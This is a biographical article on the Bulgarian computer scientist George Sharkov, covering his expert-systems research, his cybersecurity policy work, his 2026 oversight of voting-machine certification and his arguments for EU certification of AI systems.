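# George Sharkov: career in cybersecurity and work on EU artificial intelligence policy

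## Education, software career and academic posts

George Sharkov is a Bulgarian computer scientist who directs the European Software Institute Center Eastern Europe (ESI CEE), an organisation in Sofia that trains software and security staff and appraises how companies work. He coordinated Bulgaria's national cybersecurity policy in the 2010s and sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which advised the European Commission from 2018 to 2020. In February 2026 he became caretaker Minister of Electronic Governance (BTA, *George Sharkov Assumes Office as Caretaker Minister of Electronic Governance*, 2026). EU policy on AI relies heavily on technical standards and on checks that systems meet them. Sharkov had worked with similar checks in the software industry for about fifteen years when he joined the expert group, and he was one of the people who brought ideas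 from software quality and cybersecurity into the debate on certifying AI.

### Resilience, maturity models and certification

Cyber resilience is the ability to keep essential functions running during a cyber incident and to recover from it. A resilient hospital tries to keep intruders out of its network, but can also go on admitting patients if they get in. Sofia Tech Park's *Cybersecurity*, the web page of a laboratory that Sharkov heads, explains the term as maintaining an organisation's core functions in a crisis. In *Анотации на публикации* (annotations of publications), a list he prepared when applying for an associate professorship, Sharkov presents resilience as a way to prepare for "unknown unknowns", attacks that nobody can block in advance because nobody has foreseen them.

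A maturity model is a scale for judging how reliably an organisation carries out a process, such as writing software or handling incidents. Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), the best-known maturity model in software, has five levels.

Suppose a software company of sixty people wants to bid for a bank's contract and asks for an appraisal. An appraiser and a small team choose several of its projects, read the plans, change records and test reports, and interview programmers and managers, looking for evidence of each practice the model requires. At the second level, every project has to plan its work and track changes to its requirements. At the third, the whole company has to follow a common process, which each project may adapt. The company receives a rating and a list of gaps. The rating covers how the company works, so a highly rated company can still ship a faulty program.

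Conformity assessment means checking that a product or process meets stated requirements. Either the maker or an outside body may do this. In certification, an authorised body formally states that the product, process or organisation has passed. EU law requires an outside check for some AI systems. In *The European cybersecurity landscape and threats*, the slides for a talk in Sofia, Sharkov (2023) described one such rule from the then draft AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence. The rule covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if that product must pass a third-party assessment before sale.

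### From expert systems to tobacco leaves

Most of this section is based on short biographies published by organisations Sharkov worked with. Conference records and the minutes of one academic council provide some independent support.

Sharkov took a degree in mathematics at Sofia University in 1986. He then worked as a researcher at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences until 1993, when he defended a doctorate in AI. These dates come from *George Sharkov* (2026), a profile that BTA, Bulgaria's national news agency, ran on his nomination as minister. BTA credits the Academy's Institute of Information and Communication Technologies (IICT), where Sharkov became an associate professor in 2023, so the profile does not independently confirm what his own institute published.

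Sharkov published his first work in AI in 1986, the year he graduated. *Liposome Production and Protoplast Electrofusion Expert Systems* (1986), by Dimitrov, Tomov and colleagues, on which he was third of four authors, concerned techniques for making liposomes, which are tiny bubbles of fatty membrane, and for fusing plant cells with electric pulses. An expert system is a program that stores the knowledge of human specialists, usually as rules, and applies it to new cases. He and Dimitrov published two more papers in 1988. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Biophysics* extended the approach to medicine and research on the ageing nervous system, and *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning in Expert Systems for Biophysics* dealt with how such programs store knowledge and draw conclusions from it.

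Sharkov describes two software systems used in this research. KREBS, which he and Dimitrov presented in Prague in 1989, modelled biological objects and their reactions to external fields. It used a descriptive language to store each object as a "frame", a record with named slots for its properties. A separate reasoning module applied if-then rules to those records, with fuzzy logic for statements that are true to a degree and temporal logic for the order of events. *Knowledge-Based Interpretation of Biophysical Images* (Balev and Sharkov, 1990) introduced a later system, ISIA, which interpreted microscope images and video. ISIA held models of the objects and of the physical and chemical processes in view, and used predictions of an object's behaviour to recognise it and follow it from one image to the next.

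All of this AI used rules that people wrote by hand, so a specialist could read them and see which had produced a conclusion. Machine-learning systems derive their behaviour from data and have no such rules to read. In *Strategies, Policies, and Standards in the EU Towards a Roadmap*, Sharkov, Todorova and Varbanov (2021) later listed this opacity among the obstacles to assessing AI against standards.

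None of the biographies gives the title of his thesis. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, lists the specialisms of his doctorate as applied informatics, thermography, genetics and intelligent systems in its profile *George Sharkov*. Thermography and genetics match his postdoctoral work in Belgium, so the list probably combines two stages of his training. Judging by the papers, the thesis most likely dealt with knowledge-based systems for biophysics.

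The Belgian work took place in the Laboratory of Genetics at Ghent University. The team gave tobacco plants salicylic acid, a compound involved in plants' defence against infection, and used infrared thermography to measure the surface temperature of the leaves, which rose. Sharkov was the third of five authors on a 1995 article in the journal *Planta* that linked the warming to greater activity in the "alternative pathway", a side route of respiration that releases more of its energy as heat. He writes that he developed methods, some of them AI-based, for measuring the leaves automatically and matching the readings to biochemical processes. In a job application, he also says the work started a revolutionary line of research that still leads the world. The roughly 45 citations he reports are evidence that other scientists used the article, but they do not establish that larger claim.

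According to BTA, he held academic posts at the University of Plovdiv after his years at the Academy, but it gives no ranks or dates. WSA, a digital awards programme, says that from 1994 he also led international teams that built software for banking, online trading, e-commerce and business-to-business markets. Its profile of him includes no date later than 2004. Neither this profile nor the later ones name an employer, client or product from that decade, which remains the hardest part of his career to check.

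### ESI CEE and two laboratories

WSA describes ESI CEE, in Sofia, as the regional centre of excellence of the European Software Institute, a centre in Spain's Basque Country that promoted better ways of organising software work. Despite its name, ESI CEE is not an EU body. Its main business was training and appraisal. Sharkov qualified as an instructor in software process improvement and CMMI, and was accredited as an appraiser for ITMark, a scheme that the Spanish institute designed for small IT companies.

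Sharkov came to cybersecurity through the same family of models. ESI CEE runs a Cyber Resilience Lab, CyResLab, in partnership with CERT, the security division of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The institute also developed CMMI. CERT's Resilience Management Model (CERT-RMM) applies the idea of graded maturity to keeping services running under disruption. The note on Sharkov in the paper by Sharkov and colleagues lists him as a trainer and appraiser in this field as well as in software quality. His cybersecurity work therefore largely continued his earlier work of teaching and appraising organisations, using a different model.

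ESI CEE also does research and lists 20 publications on its website, 13 under cybersecurity and resilience and the rest under responsible AI and education. Sharkov presented one of its recent projects, RITHMS, an EU-funded platform that maps relations among people involved in trafficking looted and stolen cultural goods. Another project, with nine partners and funding from the America for Bulgaria Foundation, applies similar network analysis to the spread of disinformation in Bulgaria.

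Sharkov has headed the Cybersecurity Lab at Sofia Tech Park, a technology park in the Bulgarian capital, since 2016. He also leads CyResLab, which is a separate unit. According to Sofia Tech Park, the park's research consortium established the Cybersecurity Lab with ESI CEE in 2015 and manages it.

The lab's long-term research concerns "systems of systems", which are separate systems that depend on one another but have no single owner. A hospital, for example, relies on its suppliers and their hauliers, and each runs its own computers. An attack on one can stop the others even if their own defences hold. The lab models these dependencies and builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where staff practise responding to attacks. It also studies how to use AI for cyber defence and how to protect AI systems. It has a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, for work with sensitive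 equipment.

Several tools that Sharkov and his co-authors built fit this programme. Cyber Map Bulgaria collects technical data on large numbers of systems to show where weaknesses cluster, and its pilot run revealed chronic vulnerabilities in several Bulgarian industries. MonSys checks from different places in the world whether online services are available. Red Ranger is a cyber range that can connect to other ranges for joint exercises. For health care, the team designed an exercise environment around the COVID-19 pandemic, in which problems spread through the sector's logistics and supply chains. These descriptions come from the tools' makers and include no outside evaluation of how well the tools work.

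### BASSCOM, teaching and the associate professorship

Sharkov helped start the Bulgarian Association of Software Companies (BASSCOM) and became its chairman in 2001, according to WSA. He also helped start ICT Cluster Bulgaria, another industry group.

His university teaching drew on the standards he used with companies. In 2011 he and Dimitar Birov described a software engineering management programme that four Bulgarian universities had launched in partnership with Carnegie Mellon. The programme added management and business control to the technical syllabus. At Plovdiv, he and his co-author M. Stoeva ran two pilot courses for four years. Sharkov explains that they "translated" CMMI, CERT-RMM and a companion model for software testing into a form small organisations could use, and had students apply them in team projects. A full maturity model is designed for companies with staff to spare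 for documentation, so having a handful of students follow an adapted version also tests whether the method suits very small firms.

He applied similar methods to qualifications. In a 2011 paper, he, Peter Weiss and John O'Sullivan examined how to map commercial IT certificates to the European e-Competence Framework, a common list of skills for IT jobs. One industry roadmap listed 74 such certificates. In 2014, he and other colleagues used the framework to assess what university degrees teach.

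IICT's council elected Sharkov associate professor on 29 March 2023, and all 23 members present voted in favour, according to the minutes (*Протокол № 3*, 2023). He was the only candidate for the post, which was in the section "Information Technologies in Security". Members praised his publications and citations. The chair, Galia Angelova, observed that he came from outside the institute and was very busy, and wondered how he would adapt and how many of his younger colleagues he would bring along. Todor Tagarev, who has written several papers with Sharkov, answered that one had already joined part-time and that the post would be Sharkov's main employment. The vote was more than a formality, since another sole candidate for the same rank received only 13 of 23 votes at the same meeting, after a long argument about a thin publication record.

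### Where the biographies disagree

The biographies differ on when Sharkov took charge of ESI CEE. Sharkov and colleagues give 2003, as does the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, while BTA and WSA give 2004. WSA's profile calls him founder and manager of "ESI Center Bulgaria" from 2004, so the two dates may refer to different steps in setting up the organisation, but no source explains the difference.

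Other conflicts come from outdated pages. Sofia Tech Park and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance still list him as a current adviser to the defence minister. He had left that role by September 2021, when the paper by Sharkov and colleagues described him as a former adviser. BTA dates the role to 2017–2019. Sofia Tech Park also lists him as BASSCOM's chairman "since 2001", in wording so close to WSA's older profile that the two count as one source. They show when he became chairman, but not whether he still is. Both profiles also link his doctorate to Ghent, but Sharkov describes his work there as postdoctoral.

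The most recent profile, from BTA, dates both his time as national cybersecurity coordinator and his defence post to 2017–2019, while the other biographies that date the coordinator role give 2014–2017. It also lists him as a member of the AI HLEG until 2021, a year after the group's work ended.

Sources also give his name differently. BTA's *Electronic Governance Minister* (2026) uses Georgi, and IICT lists him as Georgi Ivanov Sharkov. The patronymic matches the initial in "George I. Sharkov", the name on the early AI papers, and his own publication list includes the 1990 paper with Balev.

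## Government work on cybersecurity, 2014 to 2026

Between 2014 and about 2019, Sharkov was Bulgaria's national cybersecurity coordinator and an adviser to the prime minister and the defence minister. In 2026 he spent eleven weeks as a caretaker minister, mostly preparing an election.

### Dates of the coordinator and adviser posts

The prime minister chooses Bulgaria's national cybersecurity coordinator. The legal basis for the post is a decree of 19 September 2014, cited in the Council of Ministers' national cybersecurity strategy, *Национална стратегия за киберсигурност „Киберустойчива България 2020“* ("Cyber Resilient Bulgaria 2020", 2016). The coordinator's duties included leading the work on the strategy.

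A note to Marinescu's *Interview George Sharkov* (2019) gives the usual dates for Sharkov's term, 2014–2017, and lists him as an adviser to the prime minister in 2017. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance published a note with nearly the same wording, so the two count as one source, and the information probably came from Sharkov himself.

These dates are almost certainly right for the coordinator's post. The government adopted the strategy in July 2016, so a coordinator who started in 2017 would have arrived too late to lead the drafting. BTA's later dates, 2017–2019, fit the defence post, which Sharkov held when Marinescu interviewed him in April 2019. The agency may have treated the two jobs as one. None of these biographies cites an appointment order, which would settle the exact dates. The prime minister appointed a later coordinator, Petar Kirkov, by order on 26 October 2022, according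 to BNT's *Government appoints national cyber security coordinator* (2022).

### The 2016 strategy

An interagency group of experts drafted the strategy under a prime minister's order of 20 May 2015. Universities, business associations, professional bodies and members of the public commented on the draft in April and May 2016, and the final text included some of their corrections. The government adopted it on 18 July, twelve days after the European Parliament approved the EU's directive on network and information security.

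According to the biographies, Sharkov led this work. However, a committee wrote the text and outsiders amended it, so it is not a direct record of his views. Its account of resilience still comes from his field, and the drafters cited CERT-RMM, the model he taught at ESI CEE.

The drafters judged that Bulgaria lagged behind other EU and NATO members in cybersecurity. They thought that, as a small country, it was not an especially attractive target, but that attackers could use it to reach the EU, NATO and financial networks it was connected to. They also warned that many older systems, some of them in critical sectors, had been designed without security, and that patches or firewalls added later would protect them only in part. They listed robotic systems with artificial intelligence among the technologies whose threats nobody could yet predict well.

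The strategy sorts threats by how much defenders know about them. Known threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data require ordinary information security. "Known unknowns", which include long-hidden intrusions, combined attacks and disinformation campaigns, require cybersecurity that covers an organisation's people and buildings as well as its computers. For "unknown unknowns", the aim is resilience. The strategy treats information security, cybersecurity and resilience as successive levels of maturity for a whole country, similar to the levels CMMI uses to grade a software company.

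They planned to reach the top level in three phases:

- **2016–2017:** agree on priorities, set up the main institutions and bring individual public bodies up to a basic level of security.
- **2018–2019:** make those bodies resilient, and practise a coordinated response to large incidents.
- **From 2020:** extend resilience to society as a whole, and develop specialities in which Bulgaria could lead the region.

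### What the coordinator was supposed to do

Under the strategy, the coordinator linked the politicians who set policy with the teams that handled incidents. On the political side, the coordinator was secretary to a new Council for Cyber Resilience, an advisory body under the interior and defence ministers. Its members included other ministries, the security agencies, and business, academic and non-governmental organisations. The council would propose policy, report on the state of the country's defences and oversee the projects in the action plan.

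The coordinator's operational duties included organising a national cyber situation centre and guiding the building of a network connecting incident response teams across government and industry. They also included coordinating exercises and helping to assemble mixed teams when the threat level rose.

The Council of Ministers described the network as a means of coordination and expressly ruled out a central command. The coordinator could organise and recommend, but each ministry and company kept control of its own systems. If the control systems at an electricity distributor started to fail, for example, the company's own team would act at once, without waiting for instructions, and report its status to the network. If a gas supplier and a telephone operator reported similar trouble, the situation centre could recognise a wider attack, raise the national threat level and advise other organisations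 on precautions.

This arrangement depends on organisations reporting their own failures, which companies often have good reason not to disclose. The drafters planned several rings of access with different levels of protection, and a gradual move from "need to know" towards a "responsibility to share".

These were the planned duties of the job. The best-documented result of Sharkov's years in the post is the strategy, and there is much less public evidence of how he ran exercises or handled particular incidents.

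### Extending resilience from a company to a country

Three months after the government adopted the strategy, Sharkov presented its approach at an Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) workshop in Vienna on automated decision-making in cyber defence. *From Cybersecurity to Collaborative Resiliency* (Sharkov, 2016) was largely about institutions. It set out principles for managing cyber risk and preparing for "unknown unknowns" at national level. It described government, law and business initiatives as complementing one another, and used the Bulgarian strategy as its example.

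A company's managers can order every department to follow the same recovery plan, but a government does not run most of the banks, telephone networks and software firms on which its services depend. It therefore needs their cooperation, which is why the paper's title includes the word "collaborative". According to the strategy, industry was also ahead of the state in many areas, in both capacity and initiative.

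In *Multi-Stakeholder Approach to Cybersecurity and Resilience*, Tagarev and Sharkov (2016) argued that a country has to identify all stakeholders before it can set the scope and goals of its strategy. In their view, inviting government, the private sector and academia as three blocs is not enough, because the systems that need protecting are interconnected. The Bulgarian plan therefore gave non-governmental organisations a place on the council and let them join the network in stages.

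Both publications explain the strategy's design and the reasons for it. They date from its first year, when it was too early for evidence that it worked.

### The 2021 update

The limited evidence available comes from the Bulgarian Council of Ministers' *Updated National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2021), which continued the plan as "Cyber-Resilient Bulgaria 2023". Sharkov had left the coordinator's post by then.

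The main progress was in law. The Cybersecurity Act of November 2018 divided responsibilities among the agencies and set up a procedure for cooperation between them. It also required public bodies, operators of essential services and digital service providers to meet security requirements and report incidents. An ordinance of July 2019 added minimum technical and organisational measures. The 2016 plan had relied heavily on partnership, but these laws made part of it compulsory.

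The government conceded "some delay" in carrying out other measures. It attributed this to the cost, the novelty of the policy area and the need for a new culture of "cyber hygiene". Under the original timetable, society as a whole was to become resilient from 2020. In 2021 the country was still working towards this, and the ministers wrote that the update needed realistic stages.

Reports of cyber incidents had meanwhile risen by 45% over three years, and reports of computer crime had quadrupled. Some of the increase in incident reports may reflect the new duty to file them, so the figures are weak evidence that the country had become less secure. The government also cited two serious cases, an interruption to the Commercial Register's services in August 2018 and an attack on the National Revenue Agency in July 2019.

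The update kept the coordinator's post, the system for managing cyber crises and the attention to small and medium-sized businesses. It also included a section on introducing the EU's cybersecurity certification framework.

### Adviser to the defence minister

The biographies do not describe what Sharkov advised the defence minister to do. He expressed his public views at the time in the April 2019 interview with the Romanian news agency Mediafax and its *Defence and Security Monitor*, held around a security conference.

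Sharkov told Marinescu that the same kinds of technical attack were hitting transport, communications, energy (including gas and nuclear power distribution), online shopping, mobile banking and electronic health services. He worried more about the connections among these systems than about any single one, because added complexity creates new weaknesses and lets attackers combine several methods. He thought the move to digital services was irreversible, so EU and NATO members had to bring their protection up to an equal level.

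He also argued that money could not explain all of the attacks, and he suspected other motives because of the growing number of attacks and the choice of targets. He thought disinformation around the coming elections looked like an organised campaign, possibly from several sources. He named no perpetrator and gave no particular cases, so these claims are an expert's impression. The article's headline attributes to him the statement that Romania and Bulgaria stand "shoulder to shoulder" on intelligence, but in his printed answers he refers only to active collaboration between the two countries.

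Sharkov mentioned Bulgaria's dispute over digital and machine voting as an example of doubts about security holding back a public service, and seven years later he was the minister dealing with that dispute.

### Voting machines and the April 2026 election

Bulgaria's government resigned in December 2025 after large protests over a draft budget. The acting president appointed Andrey Gyurov to lead a caretaker cabinet until an early election on 19 April 2026, the eighth parliamentary election in five years. Sharkov took over the Ministry of Electronic Governance from Valentin Mundrov on 19 February and also coordinated the organisation of the vote. BTA reported that he named public trust in machine voting as a key priority at the handover. The ministry wanted civil society groups and independent experts involved in certifying the machines.

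The most detailed outside account of the election is the *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) by ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Voters could choose between a paper ballot and a machine at polling stations with 300 or more registered voters, or 9,354 of the country's 11,836 stations. The machine works rather like a printer and produces a paper record of the voter's choice.

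The ministry certified the voting machines together with the national institutes for standardisation and metrology. It first published its method for public comment, then posted the revised version with the comments, according to BTA's *Certification of Machines for April 19 Elections Begins, Electronic Government Ministry Says* (2026). From 30 March to 1 April, the three bodies tested the machines and checked their documents against the legal and technical requirements. BTA's *Observers of Voting Machine Certification Have Received Access* (2026) reported that representatives of parties, registered non-governmental organisations and the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences could observe.

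On 3 April, specialists carried out the "trusted build", assembling the voting software from its source code in a controlled environment. They then generated a hash code, a short string that is calculated from the software and changes if anyone alters the program. Each machine printed the code at start-up and on every ballot, so people at the polling station could compare the two.

Sharkov said this guaranteed that the software had not changed since the build and that the machines could not be tampered with, according to BTA's *Ballot Hash Code Generated for April 19 Snap Elections* (2026). A matching printout does not prove either claim, because altered software could in principle print the expected code. The machines also need a separate inspection.

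On 18 March Sharkov announced that the ministry would extend this inspection to the software on all installed machines, up from 30%, with about 60 extra specialists from the state administration (BTA, *All Voting Machines to Undergo Software Check*, 2026). Two weeks later the ministry submitted a list of more than 100 inspectors. Kamelia Neykova, who chairs the Central Election Commission, said that a lack of time had limited the check in 2024. ODIHR confirmed that the machines received the certified software on time and that the ministry sent experts to check them, but did not report what share the experts inspected.

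The ministry's other large task was video from the polling stations, where phones streamed and recorded the count after voting ended. Sharkov's team promised steadier connections, an inspection of the phones beforehand, central monitoring and regional coordinators who could intervene quickly. Information Services, which developed the software, added an alert for when staff had not switched the video system on properly. ODIHR found that the video worked throughout the count and added to public confidence, although the law sets no specific penalty for a polling station that fails to record.

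By noon on election day, 0.3% of the voting machines were faulty, according to ministry figures in The Sofia Globe's *Voting underway in Bulgaria's eighth parliamentary elections since 2021* (2026). BTA's *Voting Machines Operating Normally, Interior Minister Says* (2026) reports that half an hour later the interior minister, Emil Dechev, counted reports about 74 machines, or 0.5%, and none about software. He added that the machines were behaving almost exactly as they had in October 2024. The wider inspection therefore made no visible difference to breakdowns, but it was meant to catch altered software, which a count of breakdowns does not measure.

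### Criticism of the election's safeguards

ODIHR judged the election transparent and efficient overall. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2026) repeated that judgment in its own report, but its delegation had been part of the same observation mission.

Some of ODIHR's criticisms concern matters outside Sharkov's ministry. The Central Election Commission had never set up the voting machine unit that the law requires, which limited its control over the machines. It had also left out features for voters with visual impairments because of the cost. The state certified the machines, but the law does not provide for independent certification of the separate system that processes the results. The commission and Information Services did demonstrate that system in public and presented a review of its source code.

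ODIHR also criticised the government's defences against cyber threats, disinformation and foreign interference. Nobody had reported actual interference, but delays in coordination between oversight bodies made the defences less effective, and voters knew little about how they worked. The caretaker cabinet cited the observers in support of its record, according to BTA's *Caretaker Cabinet Cites International Observers on Election Integrity Measures* (2026). The same article says the interior ministry led on disinformation, the foreign ministry dealt with foreign interference, and Sharkov's ministry coordinated the protection of critical infrastructure. ODIHR did not blame the delays on any one ministry, so its criticism does not show that Sharkov in particular was responsible. The delays do show that coordination, the central aim of the 2016 strategy, was still weak ten years later.

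### Disinformation and real-time response

Sharkov discussed speed on 27 April, eight days after the vote, at the final event of a disinformation competition for students at Sofia University's GATE Institute. He recommended RESIST, a method the British government developed for its communications staff. Its initials stand for recognising disinformation, early warning, situational insight, impact analysis, strategic communication and tracking results. Sharkov focused on the first three steps and said that practitioners now also applied the method to cybersecurity and to hybrid operations, which combine technical attacks with propaganda and other pressure.

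He described public consciousness as the most vulnerable "infrastructure". He also said that Bulgaria now had a national cyber situational centre, which coordinated his ministry, the interior and defence ministries and the State Agency for National Security. The 2016 strategy had called for such a centre. But he thought the institutions still struggled to turn analysis into action. "It is not enough to understand how something happened months later," BTA quoted him as saying, and he wanted them to react in real time.

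Sharkov also asked for accurate assessment in the same speech, which is hard to combine with speed. The 2016 strategy's drafters had warned that the source and motive of an attack are difficult to establish. During an election campaign, a government that acts before it knows who is behind a message may treat ordinary political speech as a foreign operation. The only answer from Sharkov in BTA's report is closer cooperation among institutions, scientists and experts.

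Parliament elected a government under Rumen Radev on 8 May, and the caretaker cabinet left office. The new government merged the Ministry of Electronic Governance into the economy ministry, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria's Radev Cabinet* (2026). In August the government chose Ivan Vasilev, the minister of innovation and digital transformation, to coordinate the presidential election, Mediapool reported.

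## The EU expert group on AI and the case for certification

Sharkov was advising Bulgaria's defence minister when he joined the AI HLEG in June 2018 as the expert of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. The group wrote its reports collectively, so they reveal little about his own opinions. His views are clearer in the 2021 paper he wrote with Christina Todorova and Pavel Varbanov, in which they argued that Europe had to certify AI systems as well as publish ethical guidelines for them.

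### How the Commission chose the members

The European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* set a deadline of 9 April 2018 and planned a group of up to 30. Applicants could be:

- individuals in a personal capacity (type A), who had to act independently and declare their interests
- individuals representing an interest that several stakeholders shared (type B)
- organisations such as companies, universities, trade unions and consumer groups, which nominated their own representatives (type C)

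The Commission could also add public bodies (type E) without a call for applications. It judged applicants on their knowledge of AI or a related field, such as law, ethics or economics, and on their English. Members served for two years without pay.

Nearly 500 applied for the European Commission's expert group on AI and 52 got seats, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *DIGITAL SME expert George Sharkov joins European Commission Expert Group*. The Alliance wrote that it had appointed Sharkov and that he would highlight the role of small digital firms. However, the Commission formally made the appointments, and the Alliance does not give his member type. Its wording best fits type C, where an organisation holds the seat and chooses its representative. Type B is also possible, but type A is unlikely because those members could not represent anyone.

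Some members left and the Commission replaced them from a reserve list. In *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022), Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, put the final membership at 50. Industry had 23 seats, academia had 17, and civil society and public authorities together had 10. Breton defended industry's large share by saying that the Commission needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. Sharkov, who spoke for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), helped provide that range.

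### Four collective reports

The group finished two reports in its first year. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The second report made 33 recommendations on policy and investment.

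The European Commission then extended the mandate by a year so that the group could try out the guidelines. In July 2020 the group presented an assessment list, which turns the seven requirements into a checklist that developers and users of AI can apply to their own systems. It also presented a report on how to carry out its recommendations in the public sector, in health care, and in manufacturing and the Internet of Things. The mandate ended that month, so BTA's date of 2021 for the end of Sharkov's membership is almost certainly wrong. The later date may come from the call's provision that members stayed in office until replaced.

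Sharkov's part in this work is hard to trace. He was one of 44 members at the first meeting, on 27 June 2018, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018). Officials divided the members between two working groups, one for ethics and one for policy and investment, but the minutes do not record who joined which. Some members wanted support for start-ups and SMEs, and others wanted guidelines that companies could apply in practice, with some form of oversight to make sure they did. Sharkov later wrote in favour of all of this, but the minutes do not identify who made each point, so it is unclear whether he raised any of it at the meeting.

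The later reports are just as hard to attribute to individual members, because the European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* required the whole group to adopt each text, by consensus if possible, and kept its deliberations confidential. If the group voted, members who were outvoted or abstained could attach their reasons. The four reports therefore represent the group's positions, and passages from them cannot safely be quoted as Sharkov's view.

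### Why guidelines were not enough

The 2021 paper appeared in September, five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. It is a twelve-page review of policies and standards and includes no experiment or survey. All three authors worked at ESI CEE.

Sharkov and colleagues accept the AI HLEG's definition of trustworthy AI, but write that definitions and guidelines "do not suffice" to bring companies and governments of all sizes up to a common standard of responsibility. In their view, this requires governance and certification, backed by independent audits. They also want assessors to look beyond the program to the people and processes around it, as Sharkov had done when he appraised software companies.

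They give no example of a company that followed the guidelines and still caused harm. The group's own assessment list better supports their position, because companies fill it in themselves and customers have no way of knowing whether the answers are honest. An outside audit would address this problem.

Turning the guidelines into law seemed "logical" to them at first, but the group's work "showed us the complexity" of doing so. This is one of Sharkov's few published comments on his experience in the group.

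The paper then gives the opacity of machine learning as one reason AI is hard to certify. Suppose an assessor has to find out whether a bank's credit model discriminates against some applicants. The model has no hand-written rules to read, so the assessor mostly has to feed in many test cases and compare the results, and the next real applicant may be unlike any of them. The developers often cannot predict which inputs will produce an unsafe or unfair result either, which makes it hard to decide who is liable.

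Another reason is that AI systems vary widely. A test for a credit model is of little use for software that steers a vehicle, so governments struggle to set specific goals for AI as a whole. Regulators also know less about the technology than the companies that make it. Sharkov and his colleagues warn that this leads to laws that are "too general" or "vague". Legislators may leave the rules loose so that programmers can experiment and improve their code, but programmers can also use that freedom to avoid responsibility. Sharkov and his colleagues propose guidance for each sector, in addition to shared terms and requirements.

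They also feared that national governments would misread entries in the draft Act's list of high-risk uses and block research. Biometric identification was high on that list, although the technology could make it easier for citizens to deal with public offices. A high-risk label does not ban a system, so they worried about how officials would apply the law more than they objected to its text.

### Standards in 2021

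Certification also requires standards, and few existed for AI in 2021. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, three months before the paper, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Sharkov and colleagues found that most of the work at European and international bodies dealt with terminology, threats and the handling of data. ETSI's group on securing AI had published only a few technical reports.

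Few of the planned standards covered testing, and those that did were narrow. The paper's example is a draft international specification for measuring how well a machine-learning model sorts items into classes. An assessor could use it to check how often a program correctly labels X-rays as healthy or diseased, but not whether a hospital has trained its staff to notice the program's mistakes. The AI HLEG's requirements cover human oversight as well as accuracy.

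The paper's most original point, and the one closest to Sharkov's own field, concerns the overlap between AI and cybersecurity certification. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 had already created a framework for certifying the security of digital products. Because an AI system is software, the same product could fall under that framework, the AI Act and the rules of its own sector. A maker of medical software might have to prove to three different assessors that outsiders cannot tamper with its program. Sharkov and colleagues write that the AI and cybersecurity schemes need to be synchronised, and that it is "not straightforward" how to merge the requirements or carry out the assessments, but they do not propose a way to do it. The paper has the word "roadmap" in its title but does not set out a sequence of steps or dates.

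### Regulation before innovation?

In their conclusion, Sharkov and colleagues argue that Europe needs regulation, standards and ethical compliance "more than it needs innovation" in AI. They also warn that the cost of conformity assessment will become "yet another unbearable burden" for SMEs.

These statements are compatible if the problem is how the rules work, not that they exist. The paper calls for a balance between firm limits and the freedom to experiment. It also describes trust as a condition for selling AI in fields such as aviation and defence, so good rules could help companies find customers. But its ranking does not help when the two aims conflict. Suppose a company of twelve people has a useful medical program and cannot afford the assessment. Putting regulation first would keep the program off the market, while acting on the warning about SMEs would mean changing the rule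 or paying part of the bill. The paper recommends attention to affordability but proposes no cost limit, exemption or subsidy that would settle such a case.

The ranking also depends on their belief that AI was "already quite mature". If it had been, slowing it down would have done Europe little harm. Later events have undermined that judgment. While the Council and Parliament were negotiating the Act, they added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind GPT and Gemini, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The case for regulation doesn't depend on AI being mature, but without that claim the authors needed to weigh the harm delay would do.

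### The small-business position

For the SME side, the paper cites Small Business Standards, an association that represents SMEs in standard-setting and receives funding from the Commission. In its *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation* (2021), the association welcomed common EU rules and ethical AI but had several objections to the draft.

The association thought the definition of AI was too broad because it covered expert systems and statistical methods that companies had used for decades. Under that definition, the biophysics programs Sharkov worked on in the 1980s would have counted as AI. The association preferred to regulate systems according to their use, regardless of the technique behind them.

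Small Business Standards complained mainly about cost. The Commission had estimated conformity assessment and certification at about €5,000 to €7,000. The association replied that this covered only the audit, for a company that was already fully prepared. It said consultants and staff time would cost far more, but gave no total. It also warned that AI certification would duplicate the cybersecurity schemes that SMEs were already struggling with.

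The other objection was that SMEs have few seats on the committees that write the standards, so the results often suit large companies and research organisations. Small Business Standards wanted the standards to be free and SMEs to have at least 40% of the places on a proposed expert group. Although it wanted lighter rules in some areas, it called for strong regulation of chatbots and described the proposed disclosure duty for deepfakes as "completely insufficient".

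Sharkov and colleagues say that "various digital SMEs organizations" commonly held this view, but they cite only this association. It was not an independent source for Sharkov, because the DIGITAL SME Alliance supplied input for the detailed comments. Nothing in the text indicates whether he helped write them. The paper also quotes the association as saying the draft "is likely to hamper innovation", while the August position has the milder "risks to hamper". The paper cites a September version, so the wording may have changed.

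### Data "free of errors"

The draft AI Act required the data used to train and test high-risk AI to be complete and free of errors. In their paper, Sharkov and his colleagues called this requirement unrealistic for machine learning, repeating an objection from Small Business Standards.

The final text is softer than the draft. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires data sets to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", judged against the system's intended purpose. Read literally, the draft would have barred a developer from using a collection of 100,000 X-rays if a few hundred were wrongly labelled. Under the final article, the developer has to look for such errors, correct what it reasonably can and show that the data suit the system's purpose.

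The critics were right about the wording, and lawmakers changed it. Many others also commented on the draft, so there is no basis for crediting this paper with the change. Under the new text, somebody still has to decide how much checking is "the best extent possible", and standards are supposed to help with that.

### Late standards and later deadlines

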